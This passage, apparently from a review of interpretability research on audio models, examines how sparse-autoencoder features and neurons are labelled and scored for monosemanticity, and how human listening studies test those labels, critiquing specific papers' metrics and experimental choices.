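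Singh and colleagues compared Gemini Flash 1.5, Flash 2.0, Flash 2.5 and Pro 2.5, and found that the oldest, Flash 1.5, had the highest CLAP scores overall. They call the result surprising and acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a measure of label quality. Flash 1.5 may have scored highest because CLAP gives higher scores to short, common descriptions, while the newer models write more specific ones. Testing the labels on new recordings could show whether the extra detail is correct.

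The explainers in the 2026 studies are mostly general audio-language models. Faisal and colleagues ask SeaLLM-Audio-7B only for a detailed caption. Koriagin and colleagues give Gemini more precise instructions, asking for an acoustic, phonetic or prosodic property and telling it to be specific. A conventional captioner can't follow such instructions, so its output stays close to the captions it was trained on.

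### Merging the descriptions

The model that merges the captions misses whatever they omit, and it can also report a connection between captions that have none. Faisal and colleagues instruct Llama-3 to "Describe the common sound-related concept present among these captions", which presupposes that such a concept exists.

The five top clips for one neuron in *AND* are tagged church bells, clock alarm, clapping, creaking door and clapping. The merged summary of their captions lists several of these sounds separately, along with a frog that is not in any of the tags. The captioner may have mistaken the creaking door for a frog before the captions were merged. The summary also describes the clips as loud, clear and of high quality, with some becoming gradually louder. A reader could take "loud and clear sounds" as the neuron's single meaning, but the clips suggest either several meanings or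 a shared acoustic property missing from the captions.

Calibration was meant to remove empty statements like these, but it works only when the summary of the low-activation clips contains a similar sentence. It can also remove a correct description, such as "loud" from the label of a neuron that responds to loud sounds, if the five lowest-activation clips are also loud. A more direct remedy would be to allow the merging model to output that the captions have nothing in common.

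Wu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much information the merging step loses. They tested three methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron represents one of the 50 ESC-50 classes. In one method, Llama-2 read the merged summary and chose a class. The other two skipped the summary. They computed how similar each class name was to every clip in the collection, then chose the class whose similarities best matched the neuron's activations. One compared the class name with the clip's caption, and the other used CLAP to compare it with the audio.

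| Method | AST | BEATs, all layers fine-tuned | BEATs, only the last layer trained on ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name compared with captions of all clips | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Class name compared with audio of all clips | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Llama-2 chooses from the merged summary | 72% | 52% | 16% |

The first and last rows use captions from the same model, so the captioner alone can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from using only a few clips instead of all of them, and part from the summary and Llama-2's choice. The comparison also favours the first two methods, because Wu and colleagues tried five similarity formulas for each and reported the best. With the worst formula, the caption method's accuracy on AST fell from 100 to 2 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

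Singh and colleagues give Gemini all ten clips at once, which avoids a separate merging step and lets Gemini compare the sounds themselves. However, this leaves no individual captions to inspect if the final label is wrong.

When captions exist, a researcher can trace a labelling error by listening to the audio and checking the captions against it. If each caption describes its audio correctly but the label is wrong, the error came from the merging or the choice of clips. If the captions are wrong for the edited audio but right for the original recordings, the cutting caused the error. If they are wrong for the originals too, the captioner couldn't describe the sound. The error for the "A" feature seems to come mainly from the cutting, and the error for the "ba" feature mainly from the captioner, although Aparin and colleagues did not run this comparison.

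### Whether matched names fit their features

Faisal and colleagues report an F1 of 0.60 for how well their names match the tags of FSD50K, which does not necessarily mean that most of the names are correct. They use CLAP to compute the similarity between each name and each tag, then match names to tags one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing. A pair counts only if its similarity exceeds 0.7. Precision is the share of names that have a match, and recall is the share of tags that do.

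If the test compares one list of names with one list of tags, it can't show whether each name describes its feature. Suppose a feature for barking is named "rain" and a feature for rain is named "dog barking". Both names still match a tag, so the score is the same as if they were correct. Shuffling the names among all the features would leave precision, recall and F1 unchanged.

It isn't clear from the paper that the test works this way. FSD50K has 200 classes, and the pipeline names 5,000 features. With one-to-one matching, at most 200 names could have a match, which would limit precision to 0.04. The reported precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.65 would fit about 236 names, of which 130 matched a tag. Faisal and colleagues may have merged duplicate names or used only some of the names, but they don't describe doing so.

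Alternatively, the paper may have compared the tags of each of the 10,231 test recordings with the names of the features active on that recording. Shuffling the names would then lower the score, and the result would be evidence that names fit their features on new audio. But the paper doesn't explain how it would choose among the many features active on a recording, so the safer interpretation is that the names cover many of the sounds in FSD50K.

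Names based on four random clips reached an F1 of only 0.15, probably because four unrelated recordings rarely share anything that a model can name. Names based on selected clips matched the tags far more often, so the selected clips probably tend to share a recognisable sound. However, the monosemanticity score that decides which features receive names already favours features whose top clips are similar according to CLAP. A useful control would be to name groups of four similar clips in the same way, but choose them by CLAP alone, without any activations from Qwen2-Audio. If those names matched the tags equally well, the test would provide little evidence about the features.

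A correct name may also count as an error if FSD50K has no matching tag. "Rising pitch", for example, could describe a feature perfectly but has no tag in the dataset. This makes it harder to compare layers. F1 rises from 0.49 at layer 5 to 0.55 at layer 16 and 0.60 at layer 26, and Singh and colleagues also found higher CLAP scores in the later layers of the large version of MusicGen. Features in later layers may be more coherent, or they may just be easier to put into words.

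Research on music search gives another reason to be cautious about names that CLAP selects. In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the audio vectors of CLAP and of MuQ, a similar model for music. They tested the common shortcut of assigning a term such as "piano" to the features whose decoder directions are closest to the vector for that word. The chosen features were often inactive on recordings tagged with the term. A classifier that used only these features recognised the tags about as well as guessing, with a ROC-AUC near 0.5.

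Guinot and colleagues attribute this partly to the gap between text and audio vectors, which occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space. They obtained 0.65 to 0.80 by searching for a small set of features that together reproduce the word's vector while staying close to the vectors of real recordings. Faisal and colleagues derive their labels from clips and compare text only with text, so this result doesn't refute those labels. But it shows that even when a label matches well in CLAP's space, it is still necessary to check when the feature is active.

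### Predicting activity from a label

A stronger test is to predict the feature's activity from its label, on recordings that weren't used to create the label. This is the audio version of the detection scoring used for language models. A researcher would draw clips from these recordings at several activation levels, including zero. An audio-language model, given only the label and a clip, would judge whether the label fits. The researcher would compare these judgements with the activations, then repeat the test with the labels shuffled among the features.

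The inactive clips should include sounds that resemble the label. Other recordings of men talking would show that the "ba" feature's label is too broad, but the label would score very well if the inactive clips contained only rain and guitars. Testing 5,000 features on 20 clips each would take 100,000 judgements, which is a lot of computation but far less work than having people listen.

None of the four papers reports such a test for its SAE features or middle-layer neurons. Singh and colleagues compute CLAP scores on the same ten clips used to generate the label. Aparin and colleagues give examples and word frequencies but no score for their generated labels. The experts who rated names for Faisal and colleagues listened to each feature's most representative clips. Wu and colleagues did the same and rated their own merged summaries at 3.49 out of 5 on average. These checks can show that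 a label describes the clips badly, but not that the feature responds to something else in other recordings.

Koriagin and colleagues come closest to the full test. They had Gemini rate labels on new examples, and speech features did much worse than text features. This poor result has at least three possible causes: the labels may be wrong, the features may have several meanings, or Gemini may be poor at judging short pieces of speech. Features with reliable phone labels could help separate these causes. If forced alignment shows that a feature is active on nearly every "s" and almost nothing else, the label "s" is right, and any errors in the test must come from Gemini.

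The caption method in *AND* could be adapted to test labels with less work. It already chooses the label that best predicts a neuron's activations across a whole collection, but it measures the fit on the same clips it used to choose the label. A researcher could caption a second collection once and reuse those captions to test every feature's label. However, the captioner's weaknesses would affect the test. If it captioned all speech as "a man is speaking", a correct label such as "ba" would appear to predict nothing.

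Some labels can be checked with a measurement instead of a judge. Wu and colleagues compared the 22,612 neurons in AST whose descriptions contained the word "loud" with the 32,734 whose descriptions lacked it. The top clips of the "loud" neurons had larger sound waves on average. A similar comparison for "high-pitched" gave a weaker result. Both comparisons used the clips that the labels were based on, but the same measurements would work on new recordings.

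Wu and colleagues also tested labels by their effect on a model's output. For each ESC-50 class, they deleted the neurons whose summaries named it, about 2,800 in AST on average. AST's score fell by 10.7 for that class and by 6.8 for the others. Deleting 3,000 random neurons lowered both by about 13.5, so the labels picked out neurons that mattered more for their own class than for others. In BEATs with only its last layer trained on ESC-50, the drops for a label's own class and for other classes differed by only 0.1.

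Faisal and colleagues amplified features whose names they linked to an emotion or a gender, then checked whether Qwen2-Audio's answer changed accordingly. The answer changed from neutral to happy in 75 per cent of recordings and from happy to angry in 47 per cent. These results support the names of those features, because a feature with an unrelated meaning would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer so often. As with Sadov's "th" feature, they don't rule out a second meaning.

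## Scoring monosemanticity with audio embeddings

Some researchers measure monosemanticity without labels, by checking how similar the recordings that activate a feature are. An embedding model turns each recording into a vector, called its embedding. The similarity of two recordings is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a feature's recordings are similar on average, the feature probably has one meaning. Faisal and colleagues used such a score to decide which features to name.

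### A score for images

An earlier score of this type comes from research on vision. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, rescale a feature's activations so that they run from 0 to 1 across a large set of images. They then average the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

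$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$. The formula also works for sounds, and it doesn't require a fixed number of top examples. Pach and colleagues consider this an advantage because some features are much more specialised than others.

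The weighting can still hide a second meaning if that meaning accounts for only a small part of the feature's total activation. Suppose a feature has a rescaled activation of 1 on 10 barks and 0.1 on 1,000 hums. Two barks or two hums have a similarity of 0.9, and a bark and a hum have a similarity of 0.2. Because there are so many hums, pairs of hums carry 83 per cent of the weight, and the score is 0.78. If barks and hums each accounted for half of the total activation, the score would be 0.55.

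The embedding model also affects the score. A unit that responds about equally to everything gives every pair a similar weight, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images. That average is near zero in only some embedding models. In the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the same neurons of a vision model averaged 0.01 when scored with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and 0.48 with CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP. SAE features from the last layer averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above the SAE average with DINOv2 but only slightly above the neuron average with CLIP.

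To check their score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score in 82.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But this figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in score, which ranged up to 0.9. The scores of SAE features in the later layers had a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, so two features picked at random would often differ by about 0.2. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, the preprint reports agreement of only 66 to 71 per cent.

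Faisal and colleagues report no such check for their audio score.

### The AR&D score

Faisal and colleagues compare the four clips that represent a feature best with the four that represent it least, chosen by the clip score described earlier. They embed all eight with CLAP, which gives each whole clip a single vector. Within each set they compute the similarity of every pair, then combine the results:

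$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_L^2}{2}}$$

$E_H$ and $E_L$ are the average similarities within the top and bottom sets, and $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of those similarities. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Apart from $\varepsilon$, this is the formula for Cohen's d, a common measure of the difference between two groups in units of their spread.

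Subtracting $E_L$ has a real advantage. If an embedding model gives all recordings a high similarity, both averages rise and the difference between them changes less. Dividing by the spread causes trouble, however, as three invented features show:

| Feature | Top clips: mean, deviation | Bottom clips: mean, deviation | Difference in means | Pooled deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.079 | 7.6 |
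| B | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.146 | 4.1 |
| C | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 8.5 |

A and B have equally coherent top clips and the same difference in means. B scores little more than half as much as A only because the similarities among its bottom clips, where the feature is least active, vary more. C's top clips are much less alike than those of A or B, but it scores highest because the similarities among them vary very little. The score alone can't distinguish C from a feature with nearly identical top clips.

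The score also has no upper limit, whereas the score for images cannot exceed 1. A value of 9 is therefore not on the same scale as the values Pach and colleagues report.

### Six pairs in each set

Four clips form only six pairs, and the six similarities are not independent because each clip belongs to three pairs. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from them would typically be off by about 30 per cent.

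One unusual clip can therefore change the score greatly. For example, if a feature's four top clips all contain barking, with an average similarity of 0.85 and a deviation of 0.05, the score against feature A's bottom clips is 8.2. Replacing one clip with a recording whose similarity to each of the other three is 0.25 lowers half of the pairs from about 0.85 to 0.25. The average then falls to 0.55, the deviation rises to about 0.30, and the score drops to 1.6.

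That fall is correct if the new clip shows that the feature also responds to doors. But the score would fall just as far if the fourth clip contained a bark under loud music, because CLAP embeds the whole clip, not only the part that activates the feature. The score can also be too high. If all four top clips came from one long recording, they would share a voice, a room and a microphone, so the score could be very high whatever the feature responded to.

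Using more clips would make the score steadier and take little extra compute. Twenty clips form 190 pairs, and Faisal and colleagues use far less compute to embed recordings than to caption them. Taking the clips from different source recordings would deal with the problem of shared rooms and voices.

### Bottom clips for a silent feature

The bottom set is meaningful only if the lowest-scoring clips can be meaningfully ranked. A clip on which a feature is never active scores exactly zero, and a specific feature, such as one for sneezing, should be inactive on most of the 118,356 clips that Faisal and colleagues searched. If more than four clips tie at zero, the choice of four for the bottom set has to depend on something unrelated to the feature, which the paper doesn't specify.

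If a sorting program breaks ties by file order, the clips come from whichever collection is at one end of the list. About 108,000 of the recordings come from WavCaps, a broad collection of captioned audio, and about 10,000 from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional dialogue. Four unrelated WavCaps clips might have a low average similarity, like the 0.20 of feature A. Four IEMOCAP clips would all be studio speech, perhaps by the same actor, and might average 0.70 with a deviation of 0.05. Feature A's score would then be 2.0 instead of 7.6, even though its top clips would be the same.

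If the program chose the same four clips for every feature that is silent on them, those features' scores could still be ranked against one another, because only the top clips would differ. However, the absolute scores would depend on those four clips, and features that are rarely completely silent would be compared with different clips. A random sample of a few hundred inactive clips would give every feature a more stable baseline.

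### The highest score in a dictionary

Faisal and colleagues report only the highest score in each SAE. Their main comparison lists 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 for layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio. The same three numbers appear in a second table, but there they all belong to layer 26, in SAEs of three sizes:

| Size of dictionary, relative to the activation vector | Layer 5 | Layer 16 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
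| 4 times | 6.86 | 7.34 | 9.17 |
| 8 times | 7.01 | 7.85 | 9.31 |
| 16 times | 7.06 | 7.89 | 9.33 |

The two tables can't both be right. The main comparison is meant to use dictionaries with an expansion factor of 8, so according to the second table it should list 7.01, 7.85 and 9.31. Somebody probably copied the results for layer 26 into the wrong rows. Faisal and colleagues conclude that deep layers separate meanings better, but only the second table supports this. Its highest score rises by about a third between layers 5 and 26, while in the main comparison depth makes almost no difference.

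Even there, the evidence comes from one feature per SAE, the one with the highest score. The highest score tends to rise with the number of features because each added feature is another chance of an extreme value. The largest dictionary has four times as many features as the smallest, and its highest score is only 0.16 to 0.55 greater. Those extra chances alone could explain the increase, and it doesn't show how monosemantic a typical feature is.

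The experiments on images show that the maximum score can be misleading. For one type of SAE on the last layer of CLIP, the preprint reports a best score of 0.89 and an average of 0.23 when the dictionary is 4 times as wide as the layer. At 64 times the width, the best score rises to 1.00, but the average falls to 0.13. Comparing only the best features would therefore favour the wider SAE, even though its features are less coherent on average. A feature can score 1.00 if it is active only on two copies of the same picture.

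The choice of clips affects the highest score more than the size of the dictionary does. In layer 26, the highest score was 4.76 when Faisal and colleagues ranked clips by mean activation, 5.28 when they ranked them by coverage, and more than 9 when they ranked them by the product of the two. The SAE was the same each time, so a difference in this score between two studies may come from how they chose clips.

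The high values are unlikely to be due to chance. When Faisal and colleagues replaced the top clips with random ones, the highest score averaged 2.13 over ten runs. If all the similarities were independent draws from one normal distribution, the highest of 5,000 scores would be around 3. A score of 9 therefore suggests that at least one feature's top clips are much more alike in CLAP's space than random clips. The distribution of scores over the whole dictionary would show how many such features there are.

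### What CLAP embeddings represent

Similarity in CLAP's space is useful only if it tracks the property a feature responds to. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, tested which basic properties of sound one public version of CLAP preserves. They changed the reverberation, loudness or pitch of recordings, or filtered them in the case of white noise, and trained small models to predict each property from the 512 numbers of the embedding. For a collection of clean English speech, they found:

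| Property | Variance explained by a linear model | Variance explained by a nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Spectral centroid in semitones | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Spectral centroid in hertz | none | 0.89 |

The last two rows describe the same property, the average frequency weighted by strength, on two scales. CLAP's embeddings are close to linear in semitones, which follow the logarithm of frequency, but not in hertz.

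CLAP embeddings contain a good deal of information about the room and the recording level. Four clips from the same echoing hall could have similar embeddings for that reason alone, so a feature with four unrelated meanings could get a high score. The size of this effect depends on how much reverberation contributes to the cosine similarity, which Martel and colleagues did not measure. A linear model can recover a property from an embedding even if that property accounts for only a small part of the vector.

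Loudness is easy to control, because a program can set every clip to the same level before embedding it. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), which compares encoders used for rating generated audio, does this with all its recordings. However, if a feature responds to loud sounds, this adjustment would hide what its clips have in common. Martel and colleagues note that some other audio models are designed to be insensitive to loudness. If one of those models produced the embeddings, such a feature could never score well for its loudness.

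Pitch raises another difficulty. Martel and colleagues found that the directions for reverberation and loudness were consistent across speech, music and noise, but the direction for pitch differed greatly from one kind of sound to another. The top clips for a high-pitch feature might include a soprano, a whistle and a smoke alarm. CLAP might place these clips far apart even though the feature has one meaning.

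The main problem for speech sounds is their short duration. Martel and colleagues did not test phones, but CLAP gives a clip of several seconds a single embedding and was trained to match such clips with descriptions like "a man is speaking". The top clips for an "s" feature could be a sermon, a phone call and a children's programme. The "s" sounds take up only part of each clip, and CLAP's training captions would rarely mention them. A broad feature for men reading aloud indoors could easily score higher, since its top clips share a voice type, a room type and a likely caption. The "s" feature might then not be among the 5,000 that receive names.

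A researcher could test whether CLAP is suitable for scoring phone features by comparing the CLAP scores of features that forced alignment shows to be precise for one phone with those of features that are active throughout speech. If the phone features scored no higher, CLAP would be unsuitable for scoring them.

A speech encoder might do better. The Fréchet Audio Distance study includes Whisper for its sensitivity to linguistic structure and CLAP for its alignment of text and audio. The study averages Whisper's output over all frames of a recording, but to score a feature, one could average only the frames on which it is active. The embedding model should be different from the model under study. If Whisper were used for both, two frames that strongly activate the same feature would have partly similar vectors by construction, because both vectors contain that feature's direction.

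### A score from the SAE's own activations

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, remove the outside embedding model altogether. They describe each input by the list of SAE features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average in the training data. Two inputs are similar if their lists overlap. A feature's score is the average overlap between the inputs that activate it:

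$$s_k = \operatorname*{average}_{n,m \in A_k} \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + |B_n \setminus B_m| + |B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

$A_k$ is the set of inputs on which feature $k$ is active, and $B_n$ is the set of features active on input $n$. The fraction is the number of features the two inputs share divided by the number active on at least one of them. If two inputs have 50 active features each and share 20, the fraction is 20/80, or 0.25. Filus and Pokuciński sample up to 1,000 input pairs for each feature. They call the result the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people judge similarity by shared and distinctive features.

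The reasoning is that a concept tends to appear in similar contexts. A feature for birds' wings should often be active with features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature would be active with different features each time.

Filus and Pokuciński compared this score with that of Pach and colleagues on 54 SAEs for three image models. The agreement depended on the model:

| Model | Average similarity of two random images | Rank correlation of the two scores |
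|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.90 |

The correlation is lowest for some of the SAEs on CLIP, where even random images are highly similar. Filus and Pokuciński argue that this high baseline inflates embedding scores without making features more monosemantic. Their comparison makes agreement more likely, though, because they embedded the images with the same model whose vectors the SAE was trained to reconstruct. Two images with the same active features have similar reconstructions, and therefore usually similar embeddings.

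They also deleted the features that a classifier relied on most for each type of image. SAEs with a higher average score lost more accuracy on that type. With one feature deleted, the correlation between score and accuracy loss for CLIP was 0.78 for the new score and 0.72 for the embedding score. The embedding score did better for DINOv3 (0.88 against 0.84) and BLIP2 (0.82 against 0.72), so neither score is clearly the better predictor.

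All these tests used images from Mini-ImageNet, not audio. The method would suit audio encoders in one respect, because it could compare individual frames. An SAE gives a list of active features for every frame, whereas CLAP has no sensible embedding for 20 milliseconds of sound. Aparin and colleagues found that many features carry information about a single vowel, so two frames of the same vowel may well share many of their active features.

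Choosing pairs of audio frames would take more care than choosing pairs of photographs. Pairs of frames from the same vowel would raise any feature's score, so a researcher should draw each frame from a different recording. Context can also distort the score. A feature that responds to both barks and car horns might be active mainly in street recordings, where traffic features are active too, and so get a high score despite its two meanings. A feature that responds equally well to laughter from men, women and children, in any room, might get a low score.

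### Scores based on classes

A third type of score uses annotated classes instead of embeddings. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) scores features in language models by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of a feature's values on different classes of text. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

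The method would work for any audio collection with tags, but it can give a high score to a feature with more than one meaning. A feature with a value near 5 on every bark and near 10 on every siren would get a perfect score for those two classes. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a neuron with clearly separate ranges may still count as monosemantic.

Batra and colleagues also used classes to judge monosemanticity. Besides SAEs, they trained transcoders, which use a small number of active features to predict the next layer's vector from the current layer's. Transcoders can thus show which features in one layer lead to which features in the next.

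The best transcoders explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the next layer, but in Whisper-small, Batra and colleagues found no route from one layer to the next that was specific to a single class. Across all the pairs of layers they recorded, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was 0.123, so explained variance accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in monosemanticity.

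This is a strong warning against choosing a transcoder by its accuracy alone, but it has limits. If nearly all the transcoders were very accurate, the correlation would be low because accuracy varied so little. The result for Whisper also depends on the choice of classes, because a feature for "sh" would not be specific to any class in a list of environmental sounds or emotions.

Artificial data gives a clearer test, because the researcher knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on vectors built from a known set of features. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of Whisper or Qwen2-Audio, so researchers could not detect this kind of error from an audio SAE's reconstruction accuracy.

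## Listening studies with people

A score computed from embeddings can't show whether a person would hear one kind of sound in a feature's clips. At least four teams have tested labels for audio units with human listeners. The teams asked different questions, and only one also played clips on which the feature was inactive.

### What a listener can judge

Listeners can judge, without a label, whether the clips that activate a feature share a sound. Their judgments are direct evidence of whether the feature has one meaning.

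A listener can also judge whether a label fits the clips, but a label can fit well even when the feature has more than one meaning. For example, "barking or sirens" is an accurate label for a feature that responds to both. Feldhus and Kopf find that research on language models nonetheless uses human judges most often for this task, asking them to rate a description against the examples that activate a unit most.

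The hardest task is to predict whether a new clip would activate the feature, which is the human version of detection scoring. The listener has to infer a rule from the label or the examples and apply it to the new clip.

### Choices that shape the answer

A single frame is too short to judge by ear, but adding context brings in other sounds. Playing the same moments at several lengths would help listeners locate the sound the clips share. If the clips sound alike at 0.2 seconds but different at four seconds, the shared sound is close to the frame. Clips for a feature that responds to slow speech would sound different at 0.2 seconds and alike at four.

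Marking the moment when a feature is active gives listeners less audio to search. Reid raised the volume around the peak. A cursor moving along a picture of the waveform would also mark the moment, without changing the sound. A more drastic option is to remove the rest of the recording. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), 15 people heard only the part of a recording that an explanation method had extracted to explain a classifier's decision. They rated from 0 to 100 how well it matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. They were also instructed to pay attention to audio quality, so a low rating could mean that the method extracted the wrong part or that the extract sounded bad. Any marking can mislead listeners when a feature activates just after the sound that triggers it.

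The results also depend on where the clips fall in the activation range. Singh and colleagues use the top ten clips because the single strongest may be atypical. But the top ten out of tens of thousands are still extreme, and listeners who hear only these would miss other sounds that produce lower activations, as some do in Reid's neurons 1 and 3.

Finally, a label can change what people hear. Rain and frying food both hiss, and a listener who has just read "rain" will probably hear rain. Participants in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* saw the predicted class before rating. Researchers can avoid this effect by having one group of listeners write descriptions without seeing the machine's label and another group rate the label.

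### Expert ratings in AR&D

Faisal and colleagues asked expert annotators to judge 50 randomly chosen concepts from Qwen2-Audio. For each concept, the experts listened to the most representative clips, wrote their own description and rated the automatic name from 0 to 5 for how well it reflected the core acoustic properties. They compared names for SAE features with names that the same pipeline gave to raw activations (individual coordinates of the residual stream).

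| Measure | SAE features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating, 0 to 5 | 4.29 ± 0.81 | 2.13 ± 0.79 |
| CLAP similarity of name and expert description | 0.84 ± 0.20 | 0.47 ± 0.41 |
| BERTScore of name and expert description | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.23 ± 0.41 |

BERTScore uses a language model's vectors to match each word of one text with the most similar word of the other. The paper doesn't define the ± values, but for the ratings they are almost certainly standard deviations, because they are larger than about 0.36, the highest possible standard error for a mean over 50 concepts on a scale from 0 to 5. If they are standard deviations across concepts, the 95 per cent intervals for the mean ratings are about 4.1 to 4.5 and 1.9 to 2.4, and chance in the choice of concepts can't explain a gap that large.

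The way the concepts were selected might explain part of this result. The pipeline names only the 5,000 features with the highest monosemanticity scores. Qwen2-Audio's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 8 has 32,768 features, and the experts heard a sample from the top 15 per cent. The same rule would keep all 4,096 coordinates of the raw activations. Unless Faisal and colleagues used a stricter cut-off for the raw activations, which they don't mention, the study compared the highest-scoring SAE features with coordinates of every score. Comparing the top 15 per cent of each would be fairer.

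The filter also means that the 4.29 rating applies only to names for the most promising features in the dictionary. A typical feature's name could be rated much lower.

Faisal and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or how closely they agreed. If there was only one expert, the score of 4.29 could reflect that person's generosity. They also don't say whether the experts knew which names came from the SAE, or could see the automatic name while writing their own. Whether they could see it matters because the BERTScore was 0.92, and people who describe a sound independently seldom choose nearly the same words. The agreement would be less surprising if most names were as short as "dog barking", or if the experts had already read the automatic names. Asking the experts to rate some names that belong to other features would have shown how low their scores go when a name is wrong.

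### Ratings of neurons in a sound classifier

Wu and colleagues evaluated *AND* on 120 neurons of the classifier AST, ten chosen at random from each of its 12 layers. They did not filter the neurons for coherence first, so their sample is more representative than Faisal and colleagues'. For each neuron, raters listened to five top-activating clips, wrote down what the clips had in common, and answered this question on a scale from 1 to 5: "Does the given description accurately describe most of these audio clips?"

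The average score was 2.73 for labels that CLAP chose from a fixed list by comparing text with audio, 3.24 for labels chosen from the same list by comparing text with captions, and 3.49 for the merged summaries. The similarity between the labels and the raters' own descriptions rose in the same order, from 0.24 to 0.57 and 0.72. BERTScore differed little between the methods, at 0.42, 0.45 and 0.46. These values are about half the 0.92 in Faisal and colleagues' study, although summary length and BERTScore settings could explain some of the difference.

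Wu and colleagues did the rating themselves. A small trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, had produced unsatisfactory descriptions, which they attribute to the difficulty of putting shared acoustic properties into words. They published the ratings and clips so that others can check them. However, they could hardly have been blind to the method, because they knew their own methods and a summary of several sentences is easy to tell from a phrase such as "steam rushing".

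A summary that lists several sounds can also score well on this question. A rater could fairly agree that the summary listing a bell, an alarm and clapping describes most of its neuron's clips, even though the list suggests that the neuron has several meanings. The score of 3.49 therefore measures how accurate the summaries are, not how many neurons are monosemantic.

### Confidence ratings for music features

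Singh and colleagues recruited 80 participants, 40 for Gemini's labels and 40 for the tags from Essentia's classifiers. Each participant reviewed ten features, with three clips per feature. For each feature, they picked the proposed label that best captured what the clips shared, rated their confidence in that choice and could enter their own label.

Essentia's average of 3.96 out of 5 and Gemini's of 3.19 are therefore ratings of the best of several options for each feature. Confidence was above 4 for 71 per cent of the features with Essentia's tags and 47 per cent with Gemini's. As far as the description shows, participants could reject all the options only by giving a low confidence or writing an alternative. The paper doesn't analyse the alternatives, which might have shown what both systems missed.

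Forty people reviewing ten features each produce 400 ratings, and the study covered 400 features per method, so most features had about one rating, too few to show whether two listeners would agree. Different people judged the two methods, so a more confident group could also have widened the gap. Singh and colleagues note that a typical listener can recognise a pitch or a rhythm, while an ambiguous feature may need an experienced musician. They don't report results by musical experience.

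### Clips on which the feature is silent

Among these studies, only *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, by Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), included clips that didn't activate the feature. They trained SAEs on Qwen3-TTS, which reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. Gemini labelled 500 randomly chosen features from one layer by comparing five utterances that strongly activated each feature with five that didn't. It then tested its own labels, and 92 features passed all the tests.

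Mechanical Turk workers tested the labels of 50 features that had passed and 50 that had failed. For each feature, they judged whether the label matched each of ten utterances, five that activated the feature and five that did not. Each utterance had two or three ratings. The workers were right 64.4 per cent of the time for features that had passed and 51.0 per cent for those that had failed. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

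The difference supports the automatic tests, but 64.4 per cent is low for an easy version of the task. It was easy because the active utterances came from the top of the range and the inactive ones had an activation of exactly zero. Only 18.4 per cent of the 500 features passed, so the weighted average across features is about 53.5 per cent. Gemini scored 63 per cent on the same kind of test. It may have applied its own wording more consistently than people could, or detected cues that they missed.

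The labels may be hard to use. Of the 92 features that passed, 72 describe a type of voice, such as a male narrator, and many male narrators would fit that label without activating the feature. Inattentive workers are another possible cause. Including a few features with reliable phone labels would help to separate these causes, as it would for Gemini's ratings of CosyVoice3 labels.

### Picking the odd one out

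Topic models group the words of a text collection into themes. To test a theme, researchers often show people several of its most typical words and an intruder from another theme, for example "violin, flute, cello, harp, invoice". If people reliably find the intruder, the theme is coherent. The same test works for sounds and needs no label.

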